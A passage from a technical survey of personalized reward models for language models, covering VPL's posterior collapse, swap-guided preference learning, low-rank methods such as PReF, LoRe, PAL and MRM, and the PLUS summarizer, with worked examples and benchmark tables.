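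When z doesn't help the decoder, the encoder minimizes the loss by matching the prior. In Kim and Kim's collapsed runs, the encoder's output carried some signal at first and then drifted toward μ = 0 and σ² = 1, where the KL term is zero. Replacing z with random noise from the prior barely changed the decoder's predictions.

To find out what a working encoder does, Kim and Kim swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in all of a user's comparisons in the Pets data, creating an imaginary user with the opposite taste. In a VPL model built on Llama-3.2-3B, the swap flipped the sign of the mean, so an entry of 0.9 would become about −0.9. The variance stayed the same, which makes sense because the reversed choices are as informative as the originals. A model built on the larger Llama-3.1-8B had collapsed, and the swap changed neither its mean nor its variance.

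This is the label reversal test applied one step earlier, to the vector instead of the prediction. Reversing the labels can't change the prediction unless it changes the vector, but even then the prediction may stay the same, because the decoder may ignore the vector. VPL's objective also doesn't require the vector's sign to flip. A decoder could tell dog lovers from cat lovers by any two separate points, though a prior centered on zero makes points on opposite sides of zero a convenient choice.

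On UltraFeedback-P, Kim and Kim counted active units, the entries of z whose mean varies noticeably across the test data. On P-4, VPL had 0% active units with both Llama models at all three values of β they tried, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. Its accuracy was about 57%, the same as the baseline's.

These runs don't show that the 2024 model had also collapsed, because Kim and Kim used a different version of the dataset and did not test β = 0, the original setting for these data. The 2024 model's performance fell to the baseline under random labels, which indicates that its vector was informative.

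Kim and Kim's other experiments give mixed support to the two suggested causes. The simulated users in P-4 follow fixed rules, so VPL collapsed without any human inconsistency. It also collapsed when Kim and Kim flipped a quarter of the labels. A shortage of choices doesn't explain the collapse well either. When each user supplied two to four comparisons instead of up to eight, the share of VPL's units that were active rose from 0% to 31%, though its accuracy stayed at the baseline's level.

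A decoder that gains almost nothing from z fits the collapse better than a strong pull toward the prior does, since even a weak pull can collapse z when z barely improves prediction. If each of the 1,024 entries of z adds a penalty of 0.72, the total is about 740, which a β of 3 × 10⁻⁶ reduces to 0.002. A coin-flip prediction has a penalty of 0.69, so even a slight improvement in prediction would outweigh the penalty on z. On P-2, the smallest β gave 0% active units and one ten times larger gave about 90%, the reverse of what a strong pull would produce.

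Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, also found that VPL collapsed in federated training, where people's data stay on their own devices. They attribute this to scarce data, which lets the KL term outweigh the prediction term. They saw the decoder problem too. One of their language models already had a strong bias of its own toward some responses, so they randomly blanked out that bias half the time during training to force the system to use z.

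In the same study, plain VPL did worse for new users. When a GPT-4o judge compared VPL's responses with those of an untuned model, VPL's win rate on helpfulness was 56.23% for users from the training data and 49.25% for new users. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) also reports a "posterior collapse", but describes a different fault, in which the encoder began to output invalid numbers and training broke down in two simulated control tasks.

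### Swap-guided preference learning

Kim and Kim's remedy, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), runs each user's comparisons through the encoder twice, once as recorded and once with the labels swapped, and makes three changes to VPL.

The first is an extra training penalty that rewards the pattern seen in the working Pets model:

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + 0.1 · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)).

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the variance, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The penalty is zero when the swap reverses the direction of the mean and keeps the direction of ℓ. An encoder that ignores the labels outputs the same mean before and after the swap, which makes the first part of the penalty 1 instead of 0. Kim and Kim multiply the penalty by 0.00001 before adding it to the objective.

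The second change gives z a more flexible distribution. Suppose a user's choices fit both the honesty type and the truthfulness type. The right distribution over z would then have two peaks, but a Gaussian has only one. SPL therefore passes the Gaussian draw through an inverse autoregressive flow, a series of learned steps that reshape a distribution. Each step rescales z and shifts it:

z_new = shift(z, c_d) + scale(z, c_s) · z.

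The inputs c_d and c_s come from c, an additional output of the encoder:

c_d = ½(c − c_swap) and c_s = ½(c + c_swap).

If c = (3, 2) and c_swap = (−1, 2), then c_d = (2, 0) and c_s = (1, 2). Swapping the labels turns c_d into −c_d and leaves c_s unchanged. As in P-TTT, the label sets the sign by construction. Anything in c that doesn't depend on the labels, such as the topic of the questions, cancels out of c_d.

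The third change is in the decoder. VPL attaches z to the embedding of the new response, whereas SPL uses z to compute a scale and a shift for each entry of that embedding. If one entry represented length, a scale of −1 could turn a general preference for long answers into this user's preference for short ones.

The table gives Kim and Kim's results with Llama-3.2-3B, in percent.

| Method | β | P-2 accuracy | P-2 active units | P-4 accuracy | P-4 active units |
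|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpersonalized baseline | – | 62.25 | – | 57.07 | – |
| VPL | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 62.04 | 0.00 | 56.91 | 0.00 |
| VPL | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 62.37 | 88.22 | 57.03 | 0.00 |
| VPL | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 62.29 | 14.03 | 57.00 | 0.00 |
| SPL | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 62.59 | 73.05 | 61.52 | 76.89 |
| SPL | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.28 | 93.07 | 61.56 | 82.32 |
| SPL | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 62.69 | 70.05 | 61.62 | 77.15 |

SPL never collapsed at these settings, and its training took only slightly longer than VPL's. At the middle β, it raised accuracy on P-4 from 57.03% to 61.56%, but on P-2 only from 62.37% to 63.28%. The gains were similar with Llama-3.1-8B, from 57.14% to 62.21% on P-4 and from 62.66% to 63.71% on P-2. On Pets, SPL scored 100%, while VPL with the larger model scored 75.33%.

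Most of the gain on P-4 depends on the flow. With Llama-3.1-8B, neither the swap penalty nor the new decoder helped on its own, and accuracy stayed at about 57% with no active units. The flow alone reached 59.10%. Adding either the penalty or the decoder to the flow raised accuracy to about 62.1%, almost the same as using all three. An ordinary flow, which receives c without the split into c_d and c_s, reached 60.56% when combined with both the penalty and the decoder.

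The swap penalty mattered more with the smaller model, whose accuracy fell from 61.56% to 58.53% without it. The new decoder was most useful with noisy data. When Kim and Kim flipped a quarter of the labels, the smaller model scored 61.41% with the new decoder and 58.08% without it.

*VISTA* (2026), a method that infers people's values from a few survey answers, combines the swap penalty with a correction for each user. Because a shared encoder may be slightly wrong about any particular person, VISTA starts from the encoder's mean and adjusts it for 100 optimization steps to fit that person's answers, while keeping the decoder fixed.

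### Active units without better predictions

Collapse explains VPL's failure on P-4 better than its failure on P-2. At the middle β, most of VPL's units were active on P-2, so something else must have held its accuracy down there. With the smaller model, 88% of units were active, yet accuracy was only 0.12 points above the baseline's. With the larger model, 91% were active and the lead was 0.07 points.

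The vector's size wasn't the cause, since 1,024 entries are ample for two types of user. But active units show only that the mean varies, not that it varies with the user's taste. Kim and Kim's simulated users each answered up to eight questions from a pool of 16, so a vector that recorded only which questions came up would also have active units. The swap test could settle whether the vector reflects taste, but Kim and Kim describe it only for Pets.

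Kim and Kim's version may also have left less room for improvement. Its baseline of 62%, well above chance, suggests that it includes many pairs on which both types agree. It is also larger, with about 28,000 training samples per type, compared with about 4,000 pairs per type in Poddar and colleagues' version.

Finally, even with a perfect user vector, the decoder would still have to judge which response is more honest or more helpful, and difficulty with that judgment limited Nam and colleagues' oracle. Kim and Kim report no oracle score, so SPL's 63.28% could be close to the best attainable score on their data or well below it.

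## A few weights over shared reward functions: low-rank models

VPL's decoder can use the user vector in any way it learns to, or ignore it. A low-rank reward model leaves less freedom. It writes each user's reward as a weighted sum of a few reward functions that all users share:

r_u(x, y) = λ_u · φ(x, y) = λ_u1 φ_1(x, y) + … + λ_uK φ_K(x, y).

The system learns the base functions φ_1 to φ_K from everyone's comparisons. One might reward short responses and another friendly ones, although training doesn't label them. The weights λ_u are the user vector, which has 2 to 50 entries in most experiments, compared with 512 or 1,024 in VPL. For a new user, the system keeps the base functions fixed and fits only the weights.

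The name "low-rank" comes from linear algebra. If the models' scores were put in a table with one row per user and one column per response, the table's rank would be at most K, the number of base functions. For 1,000 users and 10,000 responses, the table has 10 million entries, but with six base functions it can be rebuilt from 66,000 numbers, six for each user and six for each response.

### Fitting a new user's weights

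Suppose there are two base functions, one for brevity and one for specific facts. For each of Ines's comparisons, let d be the base scores of the response she chose minus those of the one she rejected:

- Coffee: d = (1, −0.5). She chose the shorter response, which had fewer facts.
- Rice: d = (0.5, 0.5). She chose a response that was both shorter and more specific.
- Hanseatic League: d = (−0.2, 1). She chose the longer response, which had more facts.

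The Bradley-Terry formula gives each choice the probability sigmoid(λ · d). One step of gradient descent with step size η changes the weights to

λ + η Σ (1 − sigmoid(λ · d_i)) d_i.

Start from λ = 0, where every choice has a probability of 0.5, and take a step of size 1. The new weights are half the sum of the three differences:

λ = 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 − 0.2, −0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = (0.65, 0.5).

In a new pair, response A is shorter than B but has fewer facts, with a difference of (0.8, −0.6). A's lead is 0.65 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.22, so the model gives A a 0.555 chance of being chosen. Reversing all three labels changes the weights to (−0.65, −0.5) and A's chance to 0.445. This model therefore always passes the label reversal test if the weights start at zero.

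The first step adds up chosen-minus-rejected differences, as P-TTT does. Later steps count a choice more heavily if the model still predicts it poorly. A second step raises the weights to (1.15, 0.89) and brings A's chance to 0.596, and further steps keep raising both weights. The weights (0.65, 0.5) already rank Ines's chosen response first in all three comparisons, so larger weights in the same proportion always fit her choices better. This happens often with so few comparisons, so a system needs some way to stop the weights from growing. The main systems differ in how they stop this growth and in how they learn the base functions.

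### PReF: factorizing a table of choices

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) starts from a table with one row per user and one column per comparison. An entry is 1 if the user chose response A and 0 if they chose B. The paper's method, PReF, searches for weights and base functions that would produce such a table.

A small example, with +1 and −1 in place of 1 and 0, shows the idea:

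| User | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Jonas | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Mara | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

A single pattern, (+1, −1, +1, +1), reproduces the whole table if Ines and Jonas have a weight of 1 and Mara has −1. Real tables have gaps and noise and need several patterns. PReF finds them in three steps:

1. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard matrix method, to find the K patterns that best reproduce the table, along with each user's weight on each pattern.
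2. Train a language model with K outputs to predict the patterns from the text of the responses. Its outputs are the base functions, and they can score responses that weren't in the table.
3. Adjust the language model and the weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

The third step multiplies two unknowns, the weights and the base functions, so training can end in many different solutions. Without the SVD start, accuracy varied much more from run to run. A new user's weights are easier to find because the base functions are already known. Fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best answer, and the penalty stops them from growing without limit.

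Even when the model fits perfectly, the individual base functions have no fixed meaning. If we replace φ_1 and φ_2 with their sum and difference, and change Ines's weights from (0.65, 0.5) to (0.575, 0.075), every score stays the same. To interpret the result, Shenfeld and colleagues computed the directions along which the base scores varied most and had GPT-4 label the responses at both ends. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to traits they had built into the data.

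PReF needs several people to judge the same pair, which rarely happens in PRISM. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o judge each pair in the role of 50 PRISM participants, based on the participants' survey answers. Their other dataset, Attributes, has 84 simulated users with two traits each, such as concise and polite.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that the model's score for A minus its score for B is higher in a random comparison where the user chose A than in one where the user chose B. Chance is 50%. With fewer than ten answers from each new user, PReF's AUC was 10–15% higher than an unpersonalized model's on both datasets. On Attributes, they report 83% for PReF after ten answers and 80% for VPL, but they call these figures AUC in the text and win rates in the table's caption.

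### LoRe: a basis on top of a ready-made reward model

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) computes the base functions directly from text, so it doesn't need shared pairs. It takes an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, removes its scoring layer, and uses the 4,096 numbers the model then produces for each response. Each base function is a weighted sum of these numbers. *LoRe* learns the base functions and all users' weights jointly, using the Bradley-Terry loss averaged within each user so that people with many comparisons don't dominate.

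LoRe requires each user's weights to be at least zero and to add up to 1. This stops the weights from growing but limits which users the model can represent. In the rice comparison, both base functions favored the chosen response by 0.5. Any permitted weights also give a lead of 0.5, so the model predicts the same choice for everyone. LoRe needs another base function that favors the other response to represent someone who would choose it. In a synthetic test in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, LoRe scored 50.9% with one base function and 88.8% with two, while a model with one base function whose weights could be negative scored 89.0%.

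Bose and colleagues split 1,286 PRISM participants equally into known and new users. With about four comparisons from each new user, LoRe scored 71.0% on the new users and an unpersonalized model scored 61.0%. On the most diverse PersonalLLM users, LoRe scored 93.3% and the unpersonalized model 86.4%. In the third dataset, TL;DR, 40 annotators chose between summaries of Reddit posts. With 100 training comparisons from each known annotator and 50 comparisons from each new one, LoRe scored 66.2% on the new annotators and the unpersonalized model 60.0%.

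### PAL: mixtures of prototypes

One version of the reward model in *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), called PAL-A, gives each user an ideal point in the space of response embeddings and scores a response higher the closer it is to that point. The ideal point is a weighted average of K prototype points, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. If Ines has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two prototypes, her ideal point lies on the line between them, nearer the first.

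Distances look different from weighted sums, but the two are closely related. Write y for a response's embedding, P for the matrix of prototypes and w for the user's weights, and suppose that distance depends on a matrix M. Then

−(y − Pw)^T M (y − Pw) = −y^T M y + 2 y^T M P w − (Pw)^T M (Pw).

The first term on the right is the same for every user. The second is a weighted sum of K functions of the response. The third depends only on the user, so it cancels when the model compares two responses. This leaves a low-rank model plus one function that has the same weight for every user. The other version, PAL-B, gives each user a mixture of directions that depend on the prompt. Bose and colleagues show that PAL-B is a special case of their model.

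PAL's main test on text used TL;DR with artificial labels, in which a majority of users always prefer the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. With two prototypes and ten comparisons from each new user, PAL scored 91.6% on those users. An unpersonalized model scored 55.4%, as did an earlier personalized method that treats all new users alike. This shows that PAL can tell from a few comparisons which of two known groups a person belongs to. The test satisfies the low-rank assumption by design, because it has two groups and PAL has two prototypes.

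### Meta Reward Modeling: a better starting point

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, argue that learning each person's weights from nothing leads to overfitting when there are only a few comparisons. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), learns starting weights from which a single adaptation step works well. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Start a user at the shared weights λ_0 and take one gradient step on 10% of that user's training comparisons.
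2. Measure the loss of the adapted weights on the other 90%.
3. Change λ_0 and the base functions to reduce that loss.

Like FSPO, MRM uses meta-learning, specifically model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). To give more influence to users whose choices the model still predicts poorly after adaptation, Cai and colleagues multiply each user's loss L by sigmoid((L − τ) / 0.5), where τ is the median loss in the current batch of users. A loss 0.5 above the median is multiplied by 0.73, and a loss 0.5 below it by 0.27.

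On new PRISM users, MRM scored 64.9% and an unpersonalized model 64.2%. MRM reached 65.2% with a newer reward model as its base, but most baselines used the older one. On new TL;DR annotators, with 100 training comparisons from each known annotator, MRM scored 69.0% and the unpersonalized model 67.8%.

Little of MRM's accuracy seems to come from personalization. With a single base function, a user's weight only scales the scores, so it doesn't change the ranking of responses unless it is negative. Yet adding a second base function raised accuracy only slightly. Accuracy for new users did rise as they supplied more comparisons, so the adaptation had some effect.

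### LoRe's lead in later tests

Two other groups ran LoRe and PAL on new users from the same datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent. The PersonalLLM results use the most diverse setting, and the TL;DR results use 100 training comparisons from each known annotator.

| Data | Tested by | Unpersonalized baseline | LoRe | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 61.0 | 71.0 | 59.0 |
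| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | 64.2 | 63.1 | 61.4 |
| PRISM | Lee and colleagues | 60.2 | 59.7 | 60.8 |
| PersonalLLM | Bose and colleagues | 86.4 | 93.3 | 86.5 |
| PersonalLLM | Lee and colleagues | 90.5 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| TL;DR | Bose and colleagues | 60.0 | 66.2 | 64.9 |
| TL;DR | Cai and colleagues | 67.8 | 68.6 | 65.9 |
| TL;DR | Lee and colleagues | 59.0 | 61.0 | 59.1 |

In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller language model as the base. Their own method, which also tracks uncertainty about the weights, scored 61.6% on PRISM and 95.1% on PersonalLLM.

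LoRe's ten-point lead on PRISM disappeared in both later tests. On TL;DR, where new users supply more comparisons, LoRe still beat the baseline, but by 1 to 2 points instead of 6.

A bug explains at least part of the difference. According to *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, LoRe's released code passed each chosen response to the model as plain text but each rejected one as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the chosen response from punctuation alone. Correcting this reduced LoRe's accuracy on held-out comparisons from about 98% to about 59%, the same as the ready-made reward model's. Bose and colleagues indicated in private correspondence that the bug had affected their published accuracies. The bug doesn't explain the whole difference, because their unpersonalized model could have used the same punctuation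 but scored only 61.0%.

The PersonalLLM scores need caution for a different reason. Bose and colleagues pair each simulated user's favorite of the eight responses with that user's least favorite. Users with different tastes often agree on such extreme pairs, which is probably why an unpersonalized model gets most of them right.

In Lee and colleagues' test on PersonalLLM, PReF scored 94.4% on known users and 81.1% on new ones. Both groups are mixtures of the same ten reward models, so the new users don't have new kinds of taste. The more likely cause of the drop is that PReF estimated their weights poorly from a few choices.

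### How many base functions

Adding base functions lets the model describe more kinds of taste, but it also leaves more weights to estimate from the same few choices. For a linear version of PAL-A, Chen and colleagues show that the part of the error bound due to a new user's limited data grows with √(K/m), where K is the number of prototypes and m is the number of choices. To keep that part constant, ten prototypes need five times as many choices as two.

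Bose and colleagues choose the number of base functions by validation, trying values from 2 to 50 and keeping the one that best predicts held-out comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that a developer could instead estimate the number before training any model, using the SVD of the training table. On PRISM, the SVD showed a sharp bend at about six patterns, after which each further pattern explained much less. PReF, given 40 answers from each new user, also improved little beyond six base functions. But GPT-4o supplied all the labels in that table, so the figure of six may reflect how GPT-4o plays different people rather than how people differ.

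Tests with real choices have found fewer useful directions. MRM did not improve noticeably with more than two base functions. On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between generated images, PAL outperformed the previous best model even with a single prototype. Chen and colleagues attribute this to annotators for such datasets often following a strict rubric, so that their choices reflect the rubric's standards more than their own tastes.

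### Tastes outside the shared directions

All these models assume that people differ only along the directions in the base functions. The assumption can fail in two ways.

LoRe and PAL allow only mixtures of prototypes, so a user whose taste lies along a known direction but is more extreme than every prototype gets the nearest mixture instead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL doesn't generalize to such users. PReF solves this problem by allowing negative and larger weights.

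No choice of weights can represent a preference that the base functions don't measure. Suppose Ines cares most about metric units, but the base functions measure only brevity and specific facts. The model then treats part of the pattern in her choices as noise. If the metric responses in her context set happen to be short, the fitted weights will wrongly indicate a taste for brevity. More comparisons would correct this error, but the model still couldn't represent her preference for metric units.

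Her habit of choosing short answers about cooking and long ones about history is a less clear case. Base functions receive the prompt as well as the response, so one of them could reward exactly this combination, but training would produce such a function only if enough other users had the same habit.

Shenfeld and colleagues may have encountered such users in a study with 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. They used base functions learned from the simulated Attributes users and fitted each volunteer's weights to 15 choices. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalized responses to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. Some volunteers chose the personalized response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the seven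 simulated attributes may not have included anything that mattered to the second group.

Cai and colleagues report that on PRISM, the tenth of new users whom MRM predicts worst averaged 37.9% accuracy, well below chance. Luck accounts for much of this, so these users aren't necessarily people whose tastes the base functions miss. If every user had 15 test comparisons and the model were 65% accurate for each of them, the unluckiest tenth would still average about 43%. The extra emphasis on poorly predicted users made little difference, since the lowest tenth averaged 37.2% without it.

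### Separating shared from personal taste

A low-rank model can outperform the baseline because the weights capture individual taste, or because the base functions are simply a better reward model for everyone. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* separates the two by splitting each user's weights:

λ_u = λ_shared + δ_u.

The method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), allows negative weights and penalizes large values of both parts. Setting every δ_u to zero after training leaves one reward model for everyone, and any loss of accuracy shows how much the personal parts contributed.

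One test used 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by 15,000 participants in five countries. These users had a median of 225 comparisons each, far more than users in PRISM had. On test comparisons, the ready-made reward model scored 64.0%, RBD 67% and LoRe 61%, with a gap of 6.2 points between RBD and LoRe before rounding. LoRe had memorized its training data, scoring 99.5% on it, while RBD scored 72.5%.

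RBD's entire gain came from the shared part, since removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Turning off the penalty on δ_u didn't help, and neither did testing only on people with at least 250 comparisons.

For 60 new users, the shared weights alone scored 66.6%. Fitting a personal part to five comparisons lowered this to 65.4%. Fitting it to 50 gave 66.1%, which was still no better than treating the new users like everyone else.

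On PRISM, RBD's shared direction scored 63.3% and the ready-made reward model 59.0%. The paper gives no LoRe score beside these. If the 59% from the corrected LoRe code also refers to PRISM, which the paper doesn't specify, RBD leads LoRe by about 4 points. A user's own direction predicted their choices no better than another participant's did.

To check whether RBD could detect individual tastes, the researchers added an artificial one to the PRISM data. They altered the response embeddings so that half the users preferred one direction and half preferred its opposite. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, and the model placed 99% of users in the right group. This was enough data to detect a strong taste that divides users in two. With so few comparisons, the model could still miss weaker tastes or tastes that only a few people share.

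## A summary trained together with its reader: PLUS

A written summary can state that Ines "prefers metric units", but a low-rank model can't represent that preference if none of its base functions measures units. It is hard to know what to write in a summary, though. When Nam and colleagues had a language model summarize simulated users from the Pets data, some summaries described a taste for short, factual answers or for playful animals, and left out whether the user preferred dogs or cats.

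Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS) trains a summarizer to write whatever helps a reward model predict the user's choices. It also trains the reward model to use the summaries, so the two models adapt to each other.

### One round of training

PLUS uses two language models, a summarizer with 3 billion parameters and a reward model with half a billion to 3 billion. Each round of training goes as follows:

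1. Draw a batch of cases, usually 256. Each case contains two to four of a user's past comparisons and one further comparison, the target.
2. The summarizer reads the past comparisons and writes a summary z. Its prompt asks for fewer than 50 words, or fewer than 100 on PRISM. It has no access to the target.
3. The reward model reads the summary together with the target's prompt and scores the two responses.
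4. The summarizer earns a reward of log sigmoid(r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z)), where A is the response the user chose.
5. With the reward model fixed, adjust the summarizer so that summaries with high rewards become more likely.
6. With the summarizer fixed, adjust the reward model to predict the target choices better from the summaries.

Suppose the target is Ines's choice of a short answer about freezing soup over a long one. A summary that mentions that she likes brief household instructions might give the short answer a lead of 1.2, so the summarizer's reward would be −0.26. A summary such as "asks about laundry, food and history" doesn't help to separate the two answers, so the lead might be 0 and the reward −0.69. A summary that wrongly states that she likes background detail might produce a lead of −1 and a reward of −1.31.

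This reward is the Bradley-Terry penalty with its sign reversed, so the summarizer and the reward model are trained toward the same goal. Ordinary gradient descent works for the reward model because its scores change smoothly with its weights. A summary, however, is a string of sampled words, and a tiny change in the summarizer's weights either leaves a word unchanged or replaces it. PLUS therefore trains the summarizer with reinforcement learning, which samples whole summaries, measures their rewards, and makes the better ones more probable.

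PLUS trains the summarizer with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much one update can change the probability of each word. Nam and colleagues chose PPO partly because the same summary can earn a different reward once the reward model has changed. A penalty also discourages the summarizer from drifting far from the original language model, which helps keep its output in ordinary English.

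The reward measures only how well a summary predicts Ines's choices. A summary can omit true facts about her without lowering the reward if they don't improve the prediction, and a false description would get the same reward as a true one if it predicted her choices equally well.

### Results with simulated users

The table gives accuracy in percent with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the reward model. The "new animals" column is for the harder Pets test, with bird and rabbit lovers.

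| Method | Pets | Pets, new animals | UltraFeedback-P-2 | UltraFeedback-P-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpersonalized baseline | 44.15 | 49.50 | 58.12 | 53.53 |
| VPL | 100 | 44.83 | 58.37 | 54.20 |
| Raw in-context examples | 100 | 72.50 | 59.62 | 57.22 |
| Untrained summaries | 96.20 | 85.83 | 59.90 | 56.89 |
| PLUS | 99.80 | 93.67 | 69.40 | 62.10 |
| Oracle | 100 | 100 | 69.10 | 70.60 |

On P-2, PLUS is the only method well above the baseline, and it matches the oracle to within the variation between runs. Other researchers later measured a much lower accuracy for PLUS. VPL scores almost the same as the baseline, which is what posterior collapse would produce, although Nam and colleagues attribute the score to the fixed length of the vector.

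PLUS beat the other methods on P-4 but scored 8.5 points below the oracle. Users in this version of P-4 can value several attributes at once, so there may be many types of user to tell apart. Singh and colleagues calculate that two yes-or-no choices can separate at most four types.

PLUS has a size advantage here because it uses a 3-billion-parameter summarizer in addition to the small reward model. Nam and colleagues therefore also gave the raw examples to reward models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. These scored 61.4% and 61.8% on P-2 and about 59% on P-4, still lower than PLUS with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, which scored between 66.9% and 69.9% on P-2 and above 62% on P-4.

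The new-animals test is stronger evidence that the written form itself helps. Untrained summaries scored 85.83%, well above raw examples. A reward model that has learned to use "prefers cats" has to generalize only a little to use "prefers birds", whereas VPL's encoder was never trained to represent a user who prefers birds. Training raised the score by another 8 points, but each of these averages comes from three runs and is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

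PLUS also works without rejected responses, which ordinary chats rarely include. Given only the responses a user had chosen, it scored 68.30% on P-2 and 62.45% on P-4, close to its scores with full comparisons. Raw examples without the rejected responses gave 58.55% and 56.96%. On these data, PLUS evidently gets most of the information it uses from the chosen responses. Reversing the labels would show whether the trained summarizer follows them when it has both responses.

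### Training only the writer or only the reader

Nam and colleagues also trained each half of the system alone. These are the results with a 3-billion-parameter reward model:

| Summarizer | Reward model | P-2 | P-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 3B | Fixed | 42.20 | 53.50 |
| Untrained, 3B | Trained | 59.65 | 58.75 |
| GPT-4o | Trained | 59.30 | 60.80 |
| Trained, 3B | Trained | 69.85 | 62.45 |

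A formula helps to explain the pattern. As Chen, Liu and colleagues show in *POPI* (2025), the average penalty of a model that predicts choices from a summary splits into three parts:

penalty = reader's error + H(choice | prompt) − I(choice; summary | prompt).

H is the uncertainty about the choice given only the prompt and the responses. The mutual information, I, is how much the summary reduces that uncertainty. The reader's error measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the best ones possible given the summary.

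If a population is split evenly between two types who always disagree, the choice without a summary is a coin flip, so H is 0.69. A summary that points to the right type 90% of the time lowers the uncertainty to 0.33, so I is 0.37. A reward model that ignores this summary still predicts 50–50, and its loss stays at 0.69 because its error of 0.37 cancels the benefit. If the summary describes only the topics of past questions, I is 0 and no reward model can get its loss below 0.69.

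The fixed reward models scored between 42% and 54%, about what one would expect from models that never learned to turn a summary into scores. Better summaries can't help such models. When the summarizer is untrained instead, the reward model learns, but the summaries contain little information for it to learn from.

Although GPT-4o is a far stronger writer than the 3-billion-parameter model, its summaries were no more useful on P-2. GPT-4o is prompted for the user's preferences, with no mention of honesty or helpfulness, so it has to guess what separates one user from another. In PLUS, the summarizer learns this over thousands of cases, because summaries that reveal the user's type get a higher reward. A low-rank model learns something similar when it fits its base functions to everyone's choices. With prompted personas, the writer needs no training, but this information has to come from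 the prompt or from the user's own examples.

Nam and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the prompt that names the four attributes users typically care about, which gives away part of the answer. This raised the score for PLUS by about one point on each dataset and did not change the score for raw examples. GPT-4o would be a stronger baseline to compare with PLUS if its prompt included the same sentence.

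The evidence for joint training comes mainly from P-2, where it beat GPT-4o's summaries by more than 10 points. On P-4 it led by 1.65 points, and each of these systems had only one training run.

### Real users, known and new

For PRISM, Nam and colleagues trained on about 20,000 comparisons from 1,000 participants who had answered the survey and finished all six conversations. Each context set contained three comparisons. The reward model was again Qwen2.5-0.5B, and accuracy is in percent.

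| Method | Known users, new conversations | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Unpersonalized baseline | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| Distributional preference learning | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| VPL | 60.4 | 59.1 |
| Raw in-context examples | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| Untrained summaries | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| PLUS | 62.9 | 59.7 |
| Oracle (survey ratings) | 62.6 | 62.3 |

PLUS beat the baseline by 3.1 points on users from the training data but trailed it by 3.2 points on 308 new users. Distributional preference learning, the unpersonalized model from the VPL experiments that predicts a range of scores, did best on new users and came within 1.1 points of PLUS on users from the training data.

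These gaps are small for the amount of test data. The test set had about 1,000 comparisons, so each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. If the test on new users used one comparison per person, as the later test with GPT-4o did, the 3.2-point deficit is a difference of about ten comparisons.

Nam and colleagues' explanation is that the baseline follows the majority, while the personalized models had too little data for PRISM's variety of tastes.

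The baseline does reasonably well on new users because it follows the majority, but that doesn't explain why it does better on them than on users in its training data. The new users' comparisons may have been easier, or the difference may be chance. Lee and colleagues ran the same kind of test on PRISM five times, with different splits of the data, and their baseline scored 60.0% on known users and 60.2% on new ones. The baseline's higher score on new users may therefore be specific to how Nam and colleagues split their data.

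On new users, untrained summaries gained a point and raw examples gained half a point, while PLUS lost 3.2 points. If the new users' comparisons were easier, PLUS should have gained too. Its loss looks like overfitting. When a model has trained on five of a person's conversations and then predicts the sixth, a summary can help by hinting at who the person is, even if it describes their taste badly. For a new user, that hint is useless or misleading. The trained summaries also did 2.6 points worse than the untrained ones on new users, which fits this explanation, though a gap that size could be luck.

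The difficulty of inferring a new user's taste from three comparisons can't be the whole explanation. The oracle did no better than the baseline on new users, even though it receives their survey ratings and doesn't have to infer anything from past choices.

A personalized model can outperform the baseline on new users. In Lee and colleagues' test, their own method reached 61.6% accuracy, 1.4 points above the baseline, while VPL fell below it at 58.8%. The gain may come from their training loss rather than from better knowledge of individuals. This loss moves a prediction toward 50–50 when the base functions disagree about a pair. When they replaced it with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, accuracy on new users fell to 58.1%, below the baseline. The method's lead over PAL, the next best system, was also largest with a single past comparison, when the model had the least information about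 the user.

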